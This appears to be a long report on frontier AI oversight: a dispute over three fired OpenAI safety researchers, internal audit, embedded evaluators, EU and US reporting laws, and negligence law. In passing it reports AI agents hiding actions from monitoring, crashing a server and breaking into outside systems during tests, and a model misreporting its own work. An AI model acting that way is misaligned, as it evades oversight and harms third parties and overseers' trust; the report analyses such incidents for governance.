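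In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints at length, OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and refers to a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. The company says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the sensitive information.

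The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was told, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Wang says that OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. OpenAI replied that the access itself wasn't the problem.

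Both sides agree that a leak investigation preceded the firings and that OpenAI had not approved Signal. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three researchers leaked anything, or that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety. The company may have good reasons that it can't publish without revealing the secret it wants to protect, but it could still have given the researchers a written explanation, which they say they never received.

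OpenAI's rules support part of its case, since its January policy lists unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Disappearing messages are a poor way to communicate with an investigator because nobody can later check what the investigator heard, though Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. However, the policy's section on outside reporting deals with government authorities and gives no guidance on private evaluators, whom some staff must talk to for their jobs.

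An outside evaluator can read the logs that a company supplies, but often needs an employee to say which logs matter or what is missing. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Neither Korbak nor Wang is neutral. But whichever side is right, an employee who can't tell which conversation got three colleagues fired will probably avoid several kinds of conversation.

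In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three asked the company to embed outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable, support open discussion with other safety researchers and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a memo in which a research leader said that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but six weeks later the company signed a new agreement with METR.

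### Internal audit

A safety team is poorly placed to judge whether the review process works, because it tests models, writes policy and argues for particular decisions as part of that process. Internal auditors check other people's work, report to the board and don't decide on releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that internal audit is standard at listed companies and financial firms. They found little evidence that frontier AI companies get any assurance about their governance, as opposed to particular technical claims.

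Their paper divides the work into three levels. For the invented chatbot, auditors might ask these questions.

| Level | What auditors check | Question about the chatbot | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Evaluations, refusals, filters | Do the 2,000 prompts test what the 1% limit is meant to control? | Results go out of date fastest, and the work needs scarce specialists |
| System | Access, logs, monitoring, incident response | Is the filter running in the live product, and does anyone see what it misses? | Requires access to sensitive systems |
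| Governance | Release gates, escalation, overrides | Did the executive see the failed result, and does the approval name this version? | Cannot show whether the test was any good |

A governance audit that compared OpenAI's published rules with its release tests could have revealed the gap behind the company's sycophancy episode. A system audit might have revealed, before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. A model audit is the most direct check on dangerous abilities, but it delays releases the most.

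The company then has to decide who does the work. Its own staff know the systems and keep sensitive information inside, but they may be reluctant to criticise colleagues. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to trust it with more sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The audit executive proposes a plan of audits for the board to approve. The chief executive can still make the job difficult, particularly at a company run by its founders, so the board should probably also control the audit executive's pay and dismissal.

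Audits are harder to time in AI than in most industries. The paper cites an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so about three would pass between annual audits. It discusses quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits as alternatives, and suggests different frequencies for different risks. An annual audit could suit governance, since release gates change slowly, while monitoring of live products needs more frequent checks.

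The researchers do not report a trial of these proposals at an AI company. Banks have had internal auditors for decades and still have scandals, so a company shouldn't expect too much from a new audit department. Signatories to the EU Code could use internal audit to meet its assurance requirement.

Anthropic has promised a review similar to a governance audit. About once a year, it will commission a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report was late or that the board never received the internal comments. By design, the review does not assess outcomes, so a report that came out on time but reached the wrong conclusion would pass.

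### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release, often with little time. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that outside assessments guard against "self-confirmation" and have shaped its deployment decisions. During 2026, evaluators also began to work inside the companies. The value of this arrangement depends on what evaluators are allowed to see, how long they have and who controls what they publish.

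| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Six people for four months, under an agreement announced in November 2026 | One or more organisations, with 30 days to comment |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved researchers | The report, with only legally necessary redactions |
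| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | A public review, limited only by duties of confidentiality |

The July pilot showed that access can be useful even under restrictive terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received all 61 pages of the report. It later told the evaluators that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary could not judge how much was missing.

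The terms improved in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Under Apollo's conditions, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something, for example that a monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This is a fair way to keep rumours out of a published report.

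The engineer may never get that far, though. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, says that OpenAI must approve employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal Slack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The arrangement is a large improvement on three days with a finished model, but it is nearly useless to an employee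 whose managers have ignored a finding.

The four assessors also do different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which seem necessary here.

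Anthropic made a more generous agreement with METR in October, according to Hindustan Times. METR's staff get "employee-like" access to offices, equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. This gives employees something close to the written rule that the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for, because they at least know which subjects to avoid.

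Anthropic's separate plan for outside review of its Risk Reports has strict rules on independence. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review itself. But a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The threshold for "highly capable" is very high, so the company may publish many reports before a full review is required. The reviewers also receive the report around the same time as the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided, so their criticism could influence the next decision more easily than the one under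 review. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board sees the reports, and may later require this.

### AI Assurance Levels

Companies can describe both a three-day test and a long investigation as independent assessment, so readers need some way to tell them apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit justifies.

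At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which would require much better technical methods for checking what the company had shown them.

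OpenAI's November programme doesn't fit neatly into one level. Its assessors see training data and monitoring records that outsiders rarely see, but each studies a few claims about models, and nobody seems to be examining how the company makes release decisions. Readers could miss this if an audit report gave only a level, so the report should also state its scope.

Brundage and colleagues would have audits cover information security and social harms such as facilitation of self-harm, which most safety frameworks leave out. They also want conclusions to carry expiry conditions, as audit cards do. Four months is slightly longer than the 110 days between major releases, so a company could easily have replaced a model by the time the auditor's report on it appears.

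Payment is the main unsolved problem. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, and it calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal still merits consideration, but a company or government that adopts it should get advice on costs from someone else.

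### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

Most of these checks produce information that executives can ignore. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power because of an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. After OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, they allowed it to become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025.

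Not For Private Gain (2026), a report signed by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, rated OpenAI's compliance in September. The conditions below matter most for release decisions.

| Condition | The advocates' rating |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits | Potentially noncompliant, given the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents |
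| The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve safety and security actions | Presumed compliant, but OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The committee can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant |
| Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe the company's board meetings | Presumed compliant |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant, with no sign of dedicated oversight staff |
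| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Undecided; OpenAI had named nobody, and the deadline was late October |

The committee can apparently halt a release in practice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a trial in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. The advocates' account of his testimony doesn't include the names of the models, the reasons for the delays or their length. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the agreement and still doesn't mention the power to halt a release.

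The advocates' first rating has the weakest support. A security failure doesn't show that directors were thinking about profits, since a company that cared only about its mission could have made the same mistakes. Their complaint about resources is more convincing. The committee consists of part-time directors, and all but Kolter also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". The committee may, however, have help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

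The committee's power also depends on what the company tells it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at any of these points.

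OpenAI has answered parts of the criticism. It said the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in, and in August it promised to update the Preparedness Framework. The office that filed California's lawsuit in November had also negotiated one set of the conditions.

The conditions also require OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and the advocates want the first one to explain how the committee has used its powers. The most useful additions would be the date the committee first heard of each serious incident and how many staff concerns reached it through Compliance. If none reached it in a year as eventful as 2026, the committee would have good reason to ask why.

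## Reporting findings to regulators and the public

Outsiders know about most of the findings described so far because a company chose to publish them or a journalist found out. The law now requires some disclosure. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in the European Union in August 2025, California's law followed in January 2026, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to address catastrophes. A company may therefore have to report a model's hacking skills in detail but not how often the same model fails people who are thinking of suicide.

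| Regime | Who must report | What they write | Who receives it, and when | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as applied through the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those that took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train | Safety framework, Model Report, serious-incident reports | The AI Office: framework within five business days of approval, Model Report by release, incidents within 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
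| California, SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | The public, by release; the state's emergency office, every three months and within 15 days of discovering an incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Framework, disclosures, incident reports | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
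| US federal framework | Companies that volunteer | No set report; companies give access to the model | The government, up to 30 days before release | None, as it is voluntary |

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most of these developers must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also publish a summary of the training data and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example could use that explanation to plan its own tests. It would take on the developer's duties only if it retrained the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

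Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the $10^{25}$ threshold, or of learning that they will, but can argue that their model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can apply these rules to a smaller model too.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to explain in a safety framework how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks that signatories must always assess, the company sets measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and leaves a safety margin in case tests are weak or people get around safeguards. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw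 the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company's release criteria thus become a commitment to a regulator, but the company still sets the tiers itself, and the Code gives no figure for an acceptable risk.

A company must send its Model Report to the AI Office by the day it releases the model. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it thinks the company is acting in good faith, but the company must still promptly send its reasons for going ahead with the release. In the report, the company justifies accepting the risk and describes how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. It also supplies all relevant test results, compares the risk with and without safeguards, and describes how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. It may redact only what national security law requires.

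The company also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These show the replies themselves, which the executive's one-page summary left out. But if a test has a failure rate of 0.7%, five random examples have only about a 3.5% chance of including even one failure. The company must add particular examples if they matter for understanding the risk, and the AI Office can ask for more.

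Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then updates the report every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Commission officials quoted in Foo (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their hacking incidents before the public knew.

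Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many signatories probably don't build models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports Meta's objection that the Code went far beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

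### Enforcement since August 2026

Before 2 August 2026, the European Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI offering access while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Claude Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under the fines described in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

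The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when these are not enough. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. An incorrect or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

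In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same issue describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to check claims about test results itself. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the AI Office's safety unit at just over 40 people, which is few if they have to verify the work of several laboratories.

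### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must review it every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. By the day they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of third parties. They can meet this reporting requirement with a system card that includes the same information.

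Other reports stay confidential and are exempt from the state's public records law. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the Office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year from 2027.

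The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
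- escape the control of its developer or user.

Even a major failure may not count as a critical safety incident. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face break-in, so most of the definition would not apply to it. OpenAI might still have had to report it if the agents deceived the company to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, though the company could argue that the risk was never that large. Under the EU Code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach regardless of the number of victims.

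SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That is small for companies of this size, although several violations could add up and a lawsuit brings publicity.

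Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely tracks California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws have the same revenue threshold and that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. One difference that may matter more over time is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the state could extend the reporting duties without a new law. The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), a machine-written article, gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours. That figure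 is worth checking against the statute, since it would give companies far less time than California's 15 days.

### When a government decides

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The state rules may therefore change.

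A further executive order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

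A government can therefore change a release decision after the company's reviewers, chief executive and board have all agreed on it. The argument for this is that a government may know about threats that a laboratory cannot know about, and it doesn't profit from the launch. But the company cannot build a blocking evaluation around a standard that nobody has published. It may also worry that a frank internal write-up will give the government grounds for an order. There is no public evidence that any laboratory has softened its findings for this reason, but the incentive exists, and it works against the purpose of reporting rules.

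The EU can also take a model off the market, but only if the company breaches published duties, and it normally talks to the company first. In either place, a company launching a very capable model should decide beforehand who will answer a government's questions and how it would switch customers to an older model within hours.

### Two findings, followed through the rules

The table shows what a developer covered by all these rules would have to disclose about the invented chatbot's 0.7% rate of unsafe replies and about a model that can attack well-defended computer systems.

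| | Self-harm finding | Cyber finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU, at release | Probably nothing, unless the company itself treats the risk as systemic | Results, examples and reasons for accepting the risk, to the AI Office |
| EU, after harm | Report within 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to mental health | Report within five days for a serious breach, two for critical infrastructure |
| California, at release | No result | Public summary of the risk assessment |
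| California, after harm | Probably nothing under SB 53 | Report only if the harm meets the narrow definition |
| New York, from January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| US federal | Nothing | Access to the model, if the company volunteers |

Under the EU rules, the company does not have to report the self-harm finding, that its model sometimes gives out information about suicide methods, but it must report a death if it reasonably suspects that the model played a part. If a user dies after such a conversation and the company learns of it from a newspaper, it has ten days to describe the harm, the chain of events and its response. Later reports must include the root causes and any related patterns in its monitoring data. The AI Office would probably then learn that three of the 14 unsafe replies were about methods, and that the reviewers knew this before launch.

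SB 53 does not require companies to report an unsafe reply to one person, because such a reply fits none of its categories of reportable incidents. Laws on chatbots or consumer protection may require more. OpenAI published its 91% score on sensitive conversations, although neither SB 53 nor the EU Code required it to.

European law also covers some ordinary product harms in other ways. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that chatbots must now tell users that they are machines, and that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December. The Commission has also been investigating X under the Digital Services Act, a separate law, over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)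 describes an existing ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, which might cover an extreme case of emotional reliance. None of these rules requires a company to hand over test results before launch. The rules for high-risk systems, which have their own incident reporting requirements, do not start until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

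GPT-6 Astra is an example of the cyber column in practice. OpenAI suspected on 6 August 2026 that the model might be Critical, told the public the next day and released it on 3 September. California required a public summary by 3 September and a confidential summary of internal-use risk on the quarterly schedule. If Astra also went on sale in the EU on 3 September, its Model Report was due that day, or by 24 September with the longest extension. OpenAI therefore warned the public almost four weeks before these rules required it to.

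The rules require even less reporting on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. Without a release, OpenAI does not have to publish a transparency report in California or, normally, submit a Model Report to the European Commission. California would probably learn of the model's tendency to misreport its own work only if OpenAI covered it in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI must send the state a summary of any such assessment, whatever it concludes. The Commission does count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product it sells, so heavy use by staff could mean that OpenAI has to submit a Model Report after all. Companies that keep their best models for themselves will probably test that definition.

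### What each document contains

| Document | Readers | Timing | What it adds | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | At release | Test results and safeguards for one model, including product harms the company chooses to cover | Pass marks, and who accepted the risk |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The public, with some redactions | Every three to six months | An overall estimate of remaining risk across models, and the case that benefits justify it | Ordinary product harms |
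| EU Model Report | The AI Office | By release, then usually every six months for the most capable models | How the company decided, random examples, plans for the next six months | Risks that the company did not class as systemic |
| California summary of internal-use risk | The state's emergency office | Every three months | Risks from models that only staff use | The full assessment |

The public doesn't see the full Model Report, which has the most detail about the decision. Samwald and colleagues ask for a public summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies may remove commercial secrets from it. Confidentiality lets a company describe a weakness in its filter to the AI Office without also revealing it to attackers. The company also has less reason to make the report sound like advertising if customers will never read it. However, outside researchers,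 who often find the errors in a system card within days, cannot check the full report.

A company that writes four documents about one model may also contradict itself. For example, the system card may call a safeguard robust while the Model Report lists three ways around it. The simplest protection is to record the internal finding once, with its uncertainty interval, conditions and limits, and base every public or official version on that record. Someone outside the drafting team should then compare the versions before any is published or submitted, because California's ban on misleading statements covers the company's public statements about catastrophic risk.

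### Fitting company policy to the law

Companies wrote their safety frameworks before these laws existed, and have had to work out how the two fit together. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) lists passages from the companies' published documents alongside each measure in a draft of the Code. METR (2025) wrote a template framework based on the final Code, and in November 2025 added a section on internal-use risk reports, the kind California requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a checklist for deciding who in a company is responsible for what.

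OpenAI set out its legal commitments in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers risk assessment, model reporting, security, incident response and outside advice. OpenAI describes it as applying the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework*, which also includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

A regulator with a list of duties can find the answers in one place, and OpenAI can change its internal policy without rewriting a legal document each time. But the two documents use different scales. Astra is at the top of the older scale for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project could not find Astra's level on the newer one, which runs from one to three. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if Astra is at level three, OpenAI needs a level four.

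OpenAI's obligations under SB 53 also depend on which document counts as its framework. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, made before the newer document existed, relied on a promise in the *Preparedness Framework*. If only the newer document counts, OpenAI could now break such a promise without breaching that part of the law, although a misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal. OpenAI could argue that companies should be free to promise more than the law requires without being sued over every shortfall, and companies that feared such lawsuits might well promise less. It would still help readers if the *Preparedness Framework* stated which of its commitments the attorney general can enforce.

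## Review records as evidence of due care

Regulators read the reports a company sends them, but the other side in a lawsuit can also demand the documents behind those reports, including the evaluator's one-page summary, the reviewers' objections and any message asking whether the launch could wait. People who say that a chatbot harmed them or killed a relative have brought dozens of cases in the United States. Much of the argument in these cases is about what the developer knew before release and what it did about it, and the review file is often the best evidence of both.

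### What negligence means

To win a negligence case, a person has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that the shortfall caused them harm. The review file is mostly relevant to whether the company fell short. Due care is the care a reasonable company would take in the circumstances, so a court asks which dangers such a company would have foreseen and how it would have responded.

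A company need not have foreseen the particular incident to be found negligent. Once an evaluator has recorded that a chatbot sometimes gives users information about suicide methods, the company can hardly argue that nobody could have expected a user to act on it. Skipping the test would not help much, because the court also considers what a reasonable company would have found out. After OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, any competitor with a similar chatbot would find it hard to claim it did not know about the risk.

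Courts also consider industry practice, but they don't treat it as conclusive. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

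An AI company that does no red-teaming when its competitors do will struggle to explain why. But a company that tests only short conversations because everyone else does could still be negligent if people are harmed in long ones and testing those is inexpensive. The company's own rules are also evidence. Breaking them isn't automatically negligent, but a jury will want to know why the company ignored a precaution it had thought necessary.

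### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later, Hand suggested a way to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution ($B$), the probability of harm without it ($P$) and the size of the loss ($L$). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

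$$B < P \times L$$

The invented chatbot gives about 35,000 unsafe replies a month. Suppose one in 100,000 of these replies leads to a serious injury, and each injury causes a loss of $2 million. The expected loss is 0.35 injuries a month, or $700,000. If a one-off fix costs $500,000 and prevents nearly all of that loss, it pays for itself in about three weeks, and a company that didn't make the fix would look negligent.

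The injury rate in this example is a guess, as it would be in a real file, so the reviewers should check how wrong it could be. The chatbot gives 420,000 unsafe replies a year. If the $500,000 fix prevents every injury, it breaks even when one unsafe reply in 1.68 million causes a serious injury, a rate about 17 times lower than the guess. If it prevents half the injuries, the break-even rate is one in 840,000. A company could therefore be confident that the fix is worth its cost even if it is quite unsure of the injury rate.

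The formula compares precautions, so the answer depends on which precaution the plaintiff proposes. Delaying the launch by two weeks to make the fix would leave people on the older, worse version and add about 20,000 unsafe replies, or $400,000 of expected loss on the same assumptions. Launching now and making the fix within two weeks is better under the formula. A file containing that calculation would support the decision to launch, but it would also hurt the company's defense if nobody then made the fix.

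The formula adds up money without regard to who bears the loss, even if that is a child or a bystander who never used the product. Some injuries have no sensible price. The formula also works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for losses larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it careful enough. Jurors don't usually do this arithmetic; judges mostly ask them what a reasonable person would have done.

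Jurors may also dislike seeing that a company weighed injuries against costs. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a boy suffered severe burns when a Ford Pinto caught fire after being hit from behind. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, and the judge cut this to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld that sum in 1981, pointing to evidence that Ford's managers knew the crash-test results and put off cheap repairs after weighing lives against profits. Estimating how many people a failure will hurt is still worthwhile, since Ford's problem was that it didn't make the cheap repairs.

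### How a file cuts both ways

A dated file that gives the company's reasons can show that it looked for the danger, considered alternatives and had grounds for its choice. Such a file is particularly valuable in California, where people can also sue over a defective design without proving negligence. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A company that discarded its comparison of the old and new chatbots would have little evidence of this.

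The same file can prove that the company knew of a danger. If the evaluator's page about the three replies on methods reached the executive and the file contains no answer, the plaintiff no longer has to argue that the company should have known. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have authorised or ratified the conduct, or have known enough beforehand. A recorded warning that such a person received and did not answer could be evidence for that part of the case.

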